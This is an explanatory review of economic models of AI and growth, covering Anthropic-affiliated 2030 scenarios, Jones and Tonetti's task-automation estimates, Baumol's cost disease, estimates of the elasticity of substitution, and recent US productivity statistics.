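Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory wrote the scenario paper, which the Anthropic Institute published. Anthropic's public guide to the results, *What will our economic future look like?*, credits the model to the company's economics team, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* identifies Korinek and McCrory as Anthropic economists. The scenario paper states that its views are the authors' own, but Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how people see its effects.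 Jones also co-wrote Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 paper, which gives his affiliations as Stanford University and the National Bureau of Economic Research. Because he is an author of both, the two papers should not count as independent support for the weak-link approach.

In the model, labour earns 60 percent of income, the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and σ between tasks is 0.5. Each task consists of many performances, such as individual contract reviews, and AI may handle some while people handle the rest. AI either assists a worker or does the work alone, in which case the task passes from labour to capital.

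In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4 percent of workers. The model classifies whole occupational groups as cognitive or not, so surgeons, nurses and classroom teachers all count as cognitive, though Kording and Marinescu would call much of their work physical. But AI can affect at most half of all tasks by 2030 in any scenario, and the model leaves out advances in robots.

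| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI within those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All labour tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI works alone rather than assisting | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
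| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first five rows are assumptions for 2030 and the last four are results. The third row is the product of the first two. The scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and differ little until after 2027. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. AI also speeds up research in the scenarios, but this has only a small effect by 2030.

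Workers move much less freely here than in the simpler models. Someone who loses a cognitive job has to search for another, and finds it harder to get one in a different occupation. Wages in cognitive jobs take time to fall, so employers lay people off in the meantime. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment drops by 21.5 percent from its mid-2026 level, a loss equal to about 13 percent of the labour force. The figures imply that other occupations have absorbed only about 5 percent of the labour force by 2030, so most of the movement that raises the ceiling has not happened by then.

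In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages elsewhere are 33.6 percent higher. Total labour income is almost the same as without AI, so nearly all the increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital.

Anthropic's guide lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. The reviewers also noted that the model does not track individual workers, so it captures the harm from losing a job only roughly.

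### Where the extra capital comes from

TFP rises by 3.1 percent in the substantial scenario and 13.4 percent in the extreme one, much less than GDP does. In both scenarios, additional capital contributes more to GDP growth than TFP does. Unlike the capital in the three-step illustration, much of this capital is computing equipment that does work people used to do.

How much capital is added depends on a single assumption. Korinek and colleagues suppose that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital brings forth 3 percent more capital. They admit that this is a larger increase than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because investors around the world finance computing equipment and builders can install it within a year or two. The results for other values follow, all compared with an economy without AI.

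| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| No limit | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain doubles from the top row to the bottom row, and the effect on the average wage changes sign. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, which takes income away from workers. How fast cognitive wages adjust matters less for output. Across the range that Korinek and colleagues test, from immediate to very slow adjustment, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario varies only between 36.6 and 29.2 percent.

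The extra capital required is very large. In the model, the capital stock without AI is worth about 3.5 years of GDP. Making it 56 percent larger therefore takes additions worth almost two years of GDP, and the economy has only three and a half years to build them. Annual investment would have to exceed its ordinary level by more than half of no-AI GDP. Even in the top row of the table, the extreme scenario requires extra investment of about a third of GDP a year, and the substantial scenario with the authors' preferred assumption requires about 14 percent. For comparison, Jones and Tonetti put total investment at 20 percent of GDP.

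Foreign investors could supply part of this, a possibility the paper allows for. But its model leaves out how households decide what to save, so it can't show whether anyone would provide such sums. The modest scenario needs only about 2 percent of GDP a year in extra investment. The substantial one would take an exceptional investment boom, and the 32 percent gain looks unattainable by 2030 even if AI becomes as capable as the extreme scenario assumes.

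## Growth when more and more tasks are automated

Each newly automated task raises the limit on output. This matters little over a few years, but over several decades it may matter more than any other factor. Anyone modeling long-run growth therefore has to explain how the set of automated tasks expands.

### Baumol's cost disease

If the set of automated tasks never widened, growth would fade even while machines kept improving. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while slowly improving industries, including many services, take up a growing share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease because the slow industries keep getting more expensive relative to the rest.

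Suppose people always want one chair with every haircut, and each takes an hour of work. Chair makers become 5 percent more productive every year, while barbers never improve. At first, the economy's output per hour grows by about 2.5 percent a year. After 50 years, a chair takes five minutes to make, 92 percent of all work is cutting hair, and growth has dropped to 0.4 percent. Growth slows even though chair makers keep improving at the same rate, because chairs now take so little of the total work time that making them faster saves very little.

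### How automation offsets the cost disease

American growth has not faded in this way. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter first circulated in 2017, explain why by combining Baumol's idea with a model of automation. (Charles Jones, one of the three, is also the Jones of Jones and Tonetti.)

The starting point is a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 and machines do a growing share of them. Long-run growth in income per person is g/(1 − α), where g is growth in total factor productivity and α is capital's share of income, which rises with automation. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the extra machines that a richer economy can afford. If g is 1.2 percent, growth is 1.8 percent when α is one third and 2.4 percent when α is one half. Under this model, two centuries of automation should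 have raised both growth and capital's share, but both were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

Aghion and colleagues resolve this by making the tasks complements. Two forces then pull on capital's share. Automation raises it, because machines earn the income from more tasks. More and better machines lower it, because their work becomes abundant and cheap. In a simple version of the model,

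Capital's income ÷ labour's income = (β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Here β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, and K and L are the amounts of work that machines and people can do. When σ is 0.5, the right-hand side is (β/(1 − β))² divided by K/L. At the start of the table, machines do half the tasks and can do twice as much work as people.

| | Tasks machines do | Capital's share of income | Output |
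|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 33% | 1 |
| Machine capacity doubles | 50% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Machine capacity becomes unlimited | 50% | 0% | 1.50 |
| Capacity doubles and machines take over more tasks | 59% | 33% | 1.46 |

If the set of tasks that machines do is fixed, even unlimited machine capacity raises output by only 50 percent. A single doubling of capacity achieves almost as much if machines also take over another 9 percent of tasks. If capacity keeps doubling and machines take over enough tasks to keep capital's share of income at a third, output can grow without limit. The third doubling of capacity raises output by 63 percent, and later doublings come closer and closer to doubling it. Machines eventually do nearly every task, but the people who do the rest still receive two thirds of income.

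Automation and Baumol's effect need not balance. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from data, and their productivity at the next task to be automated keeps pace with their productivity at tasks they already do. When tasks are complements, automation then raises capital's share faster than Baumol's effect lowers it, until production is entirely capital-driven.

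### How much past growth depended on automation

Jones and Tonetti use American data to measure these forces. They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The first part of TFP growth, the baseline, is the rate at which people get better at individual tasks, plus everything else that affects TFP, such as better products or a worse allocation of resources. The second part is the extra gain from using machines, which may improve faster than people. Human improvement excludes education, because the official statistics already count it as an increase in labour. Jones and Tonetti doubt that people have improved much apart from education. They suggest that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

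Nobody can observe these rates of improvement directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer them in three steps. The figures are annual averages for American private business from 1950 to 2023.

1. They measure labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per unit of labour adjusted for labour's share of income. It grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. They subtract the part due to people concentrating on fewer tasks, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at anything. Machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At a σ of 0.3, this accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points of growth, and leaves a baseline of about −0.1 percent.
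3. They attribute the rest of TFP growth, which was 1.2 percent a year, to machines. Dividing by capital's average share of 35 percent shows that machines improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

The second step assumes that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easier to automate than tasks people find easy, such as walking. If the assumption is right, the baseline is at most −0.1 percent and the machines' lead is at least 3.6 points.

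The 1.7 percent comes from an AI model. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to comb through the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For the car industry, they asked it to list 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today, such as attaching tires. They then asked what percentage of each task was automated in 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017, and averaged the answers, giving every task equal weight. For private business as a whole, they obtained these figures:

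| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks machines do | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital's share of income | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

Up to 2000, the table matches the balance that Aghion and colleagues describe, because automation increased greatly while the capital share barely changed. The lists leave out every task that has appeared since 1950, so the 81 percent is not the share of today's work that machines do.

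Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Capital's share would have fallen almost to zero, so better machines would have had almost no benefit. At least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, and TFP would have risen by about 12 percent instead of 140 percent.

As with the house firm's drafting software, the gain comes after the switch, when the machines improve, so the calculation does not show that 87 percent of growth came from the act of automating. It also assumes that inventors would have worked just as hard on a fixed set of machines, but they might have given up or looked for ways to help people do the remaining tasks.

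The result also varies widely with the inputs:

| Assumptions | Baseline growth per year | Machines' lead over people | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1% | 0.1 points | Not given |

A loss above 100 percent means that TFP would have fallen without further automation. The last row is the most worrying because, if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the baseline explains nearly all TFP growth and machines hardly improved faster than people. Jones and Tonetti give no lost growth for this case, but with so small a difference between machines and people, their formula would guarantee a loss of only a few percent. The 87 percent figure therefore depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates than on σ.

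Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. Their headline number has already changed. In a February 2026 talk, which Balsinde summarises in *Past Automation and Future AI*, they attributed around half of past growth to automation.

If automation had stopped advancing in 1987, later TFP growth would have been 57 percent lower in car making and 50 percent lower in retail, but only 20 percent lower in computers, where baseline growth was high. These losses are smaller than those from a freeze in 1950, partly because they had less time to build up.

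### Three possible long-run outcomes

Future growth depends on whether machines eventually take over every task. Jones and Tonetti compare three possibilities.

If people must always do some tasks, output can keep growing only as fast as people improve at them. Suppose machines do 95 percent of tasks in unlimited quantities, and those tasks account for 95 percent of costs. The ceiling formula then gives

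(1/(1 − 0.95))^(σ/(1−σ)) = 20^(σ/(1−σ))

This is about 2.1 when σ is 0.2, 3.6 when σ is 0.3 and 20 when σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

The figure of 3.6 applies if displaced workers stay idle. If everyone instead moves to the last 5 percent of tasks, Jones and Tonetti's equations imply that output would reach about 8.5 times its current level, even if nobody got better at any task. This estimate starts from their 2023 figures, with people doing 19 percent of tasks and σ at 0.3. It also assumes that people are equally productive at all the tasks they do, but former accountants, for example, would probably be less productive running kindergartens.

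Full automation has a very different result because machines can then do everything, including making more machines. Doubling the machines doubles output, and part of that output goes into building more machines. If the machines also keep improving, growth accelerates without limit.

In Jones and Tonetti's baseline case, people always have something left to do, but their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Capital's share of income can then settle at around 36 percent, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues, while growth either levels off or explodes. The outcome depends on a number they call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly extra output leads to further gains through more research, better machines and more capital. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, income per person eventually grows at

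Φ × n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1 percent a year. Their historical data give a Φ of 0.95 and thus an eventual growth rate of 19 percent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get there.

Because Φ is so close to 1, that 19 percent figure is not a reliable forecast. Under Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula for Φ, an automation rate of 1.5 percent a year instead of 1.7 would give long-run growth of about 7 percent, while 1.8 percent would make growth explode. No one can measure automation across the whole economy to within a few tenths of a percentage point, and asking a chatbot is an especially poor way to estimate it.

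### How quickly growth speeds up

Growth over the next few decades is less sensitive to such small differences. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, AI continues past patterns, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, machines across the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. In both, they assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year and that automation speeds up the research that improves machines.

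The latest full version of the paper that gives these settings is from March 2026. In May, Jones presented newer simulations called "continuing the past" and "Moore's Law everywhere". Moore's Law is the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

| | Continuing the past | Moore's Law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person, March | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
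| Growth in income per person, May | Rises from 2.0% to 3.0% by late this century | 7.3% in 2030, 13.0% in 2040 |
| Income relative to a 2% growth trend, May | 1.38 times by late this century | 1.5 times in 2030, 3.2 times in 2040 |

In the March version, income on the faster path becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would have to limit income first. On the slower path, the three long-run possibilities look alike for 75 years, so growth figures from this century might not show whether some tasks will always need people.

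Some of the slow path's acceleration may come from an assumption unrelated to AI. To fit the historical data, the March version includes a drag on TFP of 0.6 percent a year, perhaps from worsening allocation of resources. It then assumes that the drag fades to zero. If the drag were gone by 2075, that alone could account for the whole rise in growth from 2.0 to 2.5 percent.

The newer runs probably also use a lower σ. The blog Bayesian Investor describes a version of the paper with the same 13 percent growth in 2040 and a σ of 0.2. That value would also explain the 19 percent gain that Conversable Economist attributes to automating half of all inputs, because a cost share of one half then gives 19 percent. The figure therefore need not refer to a share of one third.

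Critics mainly object to how long Jones and Tonetti expect the weak links to last. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match human workers by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. On this view, σ would stop mattering much because the remaining bottlenecks, such as energy, would no longer involve human labour. Bayesian Investor also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what recent AI can do.

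Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that a single stock of ideas improves all machines in the model, whereas real companies have good reason to aim research at whatever limits production. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since their numbers can grow much faster than the human population. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

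Coey's point about research is persuasive, because removing a weak link earns high returns. But people have already been making such efforts, and growth was 2 percent. Faster growth requires AI to make the search for solutions much more productive than it used to be, or robots to arrive about as early as Bayesian Investor expects. Neither a σ of 0.2 nor one of 0.3 rules that out.

### When complements become substitutes

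Automating the last step of a job can affect workers very differently from automating the earlier steps. Roofers, for example, carry tiles, cut them and fix them in place. If machines can carry and cut tiles but only people can fix them, adding machines makes more tiles ready to fix, so builders want more roofers. Once machines can fix tiles too, they can finish a roof alone and compete with the whole crew.

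In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) models the automation of complex tasks with one CES function nested inside another. As long as some step of a task needs people, people and machines are complements, human work limits output, and the share of output paid to people tends to rise. When machines can do every step, people and machines become substitutes, human work no longer limits output, and the share paid to people starts to fall.

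Jones makes a similar point about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Jones expects Uber drivers to fare worse, since a self-driving car does their entire job.

Growiec's result is a reason not to use past values of σ to predict the effects of full automation. Almost all the evidence comes from economies in which people still did some essential steps. Such data could show strong complementarity until machines take over the last of those steps, and would be little help in predicting when that will happen or how wages and output will change afterwards.

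### What recent productivity figures show

American productivity growth varies widely from quarter to quarter, and estimates can be revised. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The bureau's first estimate for that quarter, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was 3.6 percent. Quartz (2026) reports a rate of only 0.3 percent for the first quarter.

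Longer periods are more informative:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity has grown clearly faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but only at about its average rate since 1947. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's slow path, but also with AI having had no effect and the 2010s having been a bad decade.

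The Moore's Law path does not fit the data so far. In the May simulation, growth on this path starts at 4.7 percent in 2020, which implies around 6 percent by now. Actual output in nonfarm businesses has grown by 2.7 percent a year since late 2019. This rules out the simulated dates but not a similar acceleration that begins later, which most people who predict explosive growth expect.

Small changes in productivity growth are hard to detect because the Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps revising its figures. In March 2026, it raised its estimate of growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, partly because people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. Its estimate of the gain over the latest year rose from 2.1 percent in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent a month later. These revisions are about as large as the entire acceleration that Jones's slow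 path produces over the next few decades.

Output per hour also differs from total factor productivity (TFP) because it rises when companies give each worker more equipment. A boom in data centres could therefore raise it without any improvement in technology. Even a real acceleration may be only a level effect, meaning that growth returns to its earlier rate once productivity has reached a higher level. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example.

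Labour's share of output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the task models, labour's share falls when automation outpaces the decline in the price of machine work. But much of the fall came before generative AI. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, when few companies had yet reorganised their work around generative AI.

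Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since late 2019, after growing by 0.1 percent a year in the previous business cycle. Manufacturing was a fast-improving industry in Baumol's time, but it now looks more like a slow one, which supports the view that physical production is holding back growth. But the slowdown began well before today's AI, so it can't show how much AI will eventually help.

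A large effect would be easy to recognise. Three years of 5 percent productivity growth would put output per hour about 8 percent above its long-run trend, far more than data revisions could explain. If growth rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 percent, a gap of that size would take about 26 years to open.

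## Estimates of the cost share and the elasticity

Growth statistics may take decades to show how much AI raises output. Until then, any estimate of the ceiling depends on the cost share of cognitive work and on σ, both of which economists can try to measure from existing data. Measures of the cost share differ by a factor of about two. Estimates of σ range from 0.3 to above 10, mostly because they describe different pairs of inputs.

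### How much of the economy is cognitive work

Jones and Tonetti reached their share of one third by assuming that half of all pay goes to cognitive tasks. Other researchers have tried to measure that fraction.

The research group Epoch AI had the language model GPT-4o label each task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as remote or not. The model labelled 34 percent of tasks as remote. Jones and Tonetti's figure is similar, but it is a share of GDP rather than of tasks. If labour receives 60 percent of income and remote tasks earn average pay, those tasks account for only about 20 percent of GDP.

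In 2020, Dingel and Neiman classified whole jobs rather than individual tasks. They found that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46 percent of wages. Epoch AI's labels imply far fewer such jobs, since only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks marked as remote. Epoch AI suggests that standards for what can be done remotely changed during the pandemic.

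Other measures are higher. According to Kording and Marinescu, 34 percent of American workers do not use a keyboard, and manual occupations account for 44 percent of jobs but only 30 percent of earnings. By these measures, cognitive work accounts for roughly two thirds of workers, or 70 percent of earnings. The cognitive occupations in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues employ 62.4 percent of workers.

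The table converts these measures into shares of GDP and gives the ceiling with all other inputs fixed. It uses a labour share of 60 percent, except in Jones and Tonetti's row, which uses two thirds.

| Measure of cognitive work | Share of labour | Share of GDP | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks GPT-4o labelled remote | 34% of tasks | 20% | +10% | +26% |
| Jobs people can do from home | 46% of wages | 28% | +15% | +38% |
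| Jones and Tonetti's assumption | 50% of pay | 33% | +19% | +50% |
| Cognitive occupations | 62% of workers | 37% | +22% | +60% |
| Jobs that involve a keyboard | 66% of workers | 40% | +24% | +66% |
| Non-manual occupations | 70% of earnings | 42% | +26% | +72% |

The last three rows overstate cognitive work if it includes only work that doesn't require someone to be physically present. A nurse, for example, types notes but spends much of the day at bedsides. The first row is probably too low, because it gives every task equal weight, and the jobs that Dingel and Neiman classified as remote pay about a quarter more than the average job. If remote tasks earn the same premium, they account for 42 percent of pay, or 25 percent of GDP. Computers, which already do cognitive work, add about 3 percentage points.

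A share between 25 and 30 percent therefore fits the definition best, so one third is a little high but reasonable. The share would be about an eighth lower using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest labour share of 52.7 percent. It would be higher if it included the offices that cognitive workers occupy, which the economy could put to other uses.

### What the capital–labour studies find

σ is harder to pin down. Most of the evidence concerns capital and labour, because statisticians have recorded wages, hours and investment for decades. The basic method is to see how much more machinery firms use per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of machinery.

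Wages rarely change while everything else stays the same. A better machine may both raise wages and lead firms to buy more equipment, and an economist who attributes all the new equipment to the higher wages will overestimate σ.

For their meta-analysis, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9. They concluded that three problems explain this high figure:

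- Publication bias, which arises when the results that researchers publish differ systematically from those they leave out. For example, a negative elasticity makes no sense, so researchers may discard estimates that are too low by chance and keep those that are too high.
- Comparisons between countries, which differ in much more than their wages.
- Leaving out the condition that firms add capital until the last unit earns just what it costs.

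Without these problems, the average estimate would be 0.3. With a cost share of one third, output could rise at most 38-fold if σ were 0.9, but at most 19 percent if σ were 0.3. But the 0.3 figure is a prediction of what a well-designed study would find, so it depends on which designs Gechert and colleagues consider sound.

Two recent studies that Jones and Tonetti cite give somewhat higher values. Young (2025) finds about 0.4 to 0.5 in data on American industries, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7 in American manufacturing.

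None of these figures measures substitution between cognitive work and physical inputs. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that no direct measurement exists, and they use 0.6, the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range. They reason that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like a cognitive one. The match is loose, since labour includes roofers and capital includes spreadsheet software. If in-person work is about half of all labour, using the capital–labour figure treats a large part of the physical inputs as cognitive.

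### Estimates for other pairs of inputs

Comparisons between occupations are more relevant, because some occupations consist mostly of cognitive work and others mostly of physical work. Korinek and colleagues base their elasticity of 0.5 on an estimate by Humlum (2019) for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates, such as that of Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019), are above one. An elasticity above one would remove the ceiling on output.

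Epoch AI looks at skilled and unskilled labour, on the grounds that jobs requiring a degree are more likely to be remote. It cites a meta-analysis of 682 estimates of the elasticity, most between 1 and 3, which concluded that the true value might be closer to 4. But education is a poor guide to whether a job can be done remotely. Surgeons are highly skilled and have to be in the operating theatre, while many call-centre workers have no degree and could work from anywhere.

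Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) made a newer estimate that treats AI as a separate input, in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. To measure the amount of AI capital, they first estimated how the price of AI chips depends on speed, memory and power use. They found that the price of chips of a given quality fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024. Adjusted for quality, the stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024.

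They then chose the values of σ and other parameters that best reproduced American data on wages, labour's share of income and the returns on different kinds of capital. The resulting σ between AI capital and a combination of skilled workers and equipment was about 0.89, which makes them complements, but only just. AI has a weight of only about 2.4 percent in production, so the estimate comes from a period when AI was a minor input. Since skilled workers do much of the cognitive work, the 0.89 partly measures how AI combines with other cognitive work.

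The last column of the table shows what each value would imply if it were the σ between cognitive work and physical inputs, with a cost share of one third and other inputs fixed.

| Inputs compared | Source | Estimated σ | Output ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour, uncorrected average | Gechert and colleagues | 0.9 | 38 times |
| Capital and labour, corrected average | Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 | 1.19 times |
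| Capital and labour, US industries | Young | 0.4–0.5 | 1.3–1.5 times |
| Capital and labour, US manufacturing | Oberfield and Raval | 0.5–0.7 | 1.5–2.6 times |
| Three groups of occupations | Humlum | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| Occupations | Burstein, Morales and Vogel | Above 1 | None |
| AI capital and skilled labour with equipment | Luduvice and Pinheiro | 0.89 | 27 times |
| Skilled and unskilled labour | Meta-analysis cited by Epoch AI | 1–3, perhaps 4 | None |

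### The pandemic as an experiment

Epoch AI also tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between remote and non-remote work directly. In 2020, about a third of American workers moved to remote work, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent, and Epoch AI attributes much of that fall to people leaving the labour force. It argues that output should have collapsed if remote work were a poor substitute for on-site work. Epoch AI then fitted a CES function to American data since 2008 and got an elasticity (σ) of 12.9.

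Epoch AI advises readers to take that number "with a huge grain of salt". The method has a basic flaw, because moving a job home does not replace physical work with cognitive work. An accountant who moved from an office to a kitchen table was doing the same work in a different place. The people who went home were mostly those whose tasks never required them to be on site, while nurses, warehouse staff and farm workers generally kept going to work. Government income support also propped up spending. Epoch AI itself notes that people may have underestimated how much work could be done remotely, which would raise the cost share and not σ.

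Such a high σ also leads to implausible results. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario uses a σ of 10 and assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs. If the number of remote workers then grew a thousandfold, the CES formula would imply an economy about 300 times as large, with hardly any more construction workers, farmland or steel. In the pessimistic scenario, with a σ of 0.5, output roughly doubles. Epoch AI takes that value from studies of how readily people substitute other goods for food, so it is also borrowed from another context.

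### What the falling income share of computers implies

The strongest indirect evidence for a low σ is the decline in computers' share of income. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of American business income in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent.

The size of the fall in computers' share of income can also be used to estimate σ. In a CES function, each halving of computing's relative price multiplies the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else by (½)^(1−σ). Kording and Marinescu say the price of computation halves about every two years, which means twelve halvings between 2000 and 2024. If σ were 0.3, computers' share of income would have fallen from 4.3 percent to about 0.01 percent. It fell only to 3.0 percent, which implies a σ of about 0.96. If the price of computing services, including software and support, fell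 by just 10 percent a year, the implied σ is about 0.85.

The small fall could be consistent with a low σ because computers kept taking over new tasks, such as selling plane tickets and storing photographs. This automation may have offset most of the decline that a σ of 0.3 would otherwise have caused, just as automation kept capital's overall share steady for decades. It would also explain the rise in the late 1990s, which a σ below one cannot explain on its own.

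The data fit either a low σ with a rapid spread of computers into new tasks or a σ just below one with little spread. The first explanation is more believable because computers did take over many tasks. Still, the income share supports a σ below one without favouring 0.3 over 0.6 or 0.8.

Kording and Marinescu add that information technology contributed at most about 1 percentage point a year to growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. They see this as a sign of diminishing returns to machine intelligence. But the contribution was modest mainly because computers earned a small share of income. An input that earns 4 percent of income and grows by 25 percent a year contributes 1 point whatever σ is.

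They also cite surveys of chatbot users. In the United States in 2024, users reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time, or 1.4 percent when averaged across all workers. These savings came from early tools that many people barely used, so they provide almost no evidence about σ when cognitive work is abundant.

### Is the capital–labour figure an upper bound?

Jones and Tonetti argue that the capital–labour elasticity is an upper bound on σ between tasks, though they do not equate capital and labour with physical and cognitive tasks. If builders' wages rise, customers may choose designs that need less on-site labour, which is substitution between tasks. Builders may also buy machines to do work their crews did by hand, which moves tasks from labour to capital. Both responses raise capital per worker, and the capital–labour studies measure them together, so substitution between tasks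 alone must be smaller than the measured total.

By this argument, capital–labour elasticity estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 are consistent with a task σ of 0.3. But if Gechert and colleagues are right that the capital–labour elasticity is 0.3, the task σ should be lower than that. With a σ of 0.2 and a cost share of one third, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only 11 percent.

The bound assumes that people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, which Coey questions. They often work together, as when a carpenter uses a saw, and a second saw does not replace the carpenter. If many tasks are like this, the capital–labour elasticity could be low even if customers switch easily between tasks, such as from on-site carpentry to factory-made panels. The measured figure would then average low substitution within tasks and higher substitution between them, so it would no longer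 be an upper bound.

Even where the bound holds, it applies to a fixed set of tasks. When cognitive work becomes very cheap, firms will look for ways to substitute it for physical work, just as builders buy machines when wages rise. The total response could therefore be larger than the task σ implies, for the same reason that the capital–labour elasticity is larger.

### Applying σ far outside the data

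Even a perfect estimate of today's σ could be a poor guide to an economy with unlimited cognitive work. Suppose a college offers online and classroom courses that students like equally. An online course takes three hours of cognitive work and one hour of physical work, such as filming. A classroom course takes one hour of cognitive work and three of physical. With 100 hours of each kind of work, the college can run 25 courses of each type, or 50 in total.

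| Cognitive hours | Physical hours | Online courses | Classroom courses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the first three rows, an extra hour of either cognitive or physical work adds a quarter of a course, so the two inputs are perfect substitutes and σ is infinite. Once the college has given up classroom teaching, σ drops to zero, because each course still needs an hour of filming. An economist who saw only the first three rows would wrongly predict 275 courses from 1,000 cognitive hours.

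This seriously weakens any inference from a high σ today to explosive growth. It also means that if an economy's σ looks low now, its output ceiling could be even lower than the CES formula gives.

Other changes would raise the elasticity σ over time. A builder with a yard full of equipment cannot change methods this year, but may switch to factory-made houses when the equipment wears out. Studies based on year-to-year changes miss such adjustments.

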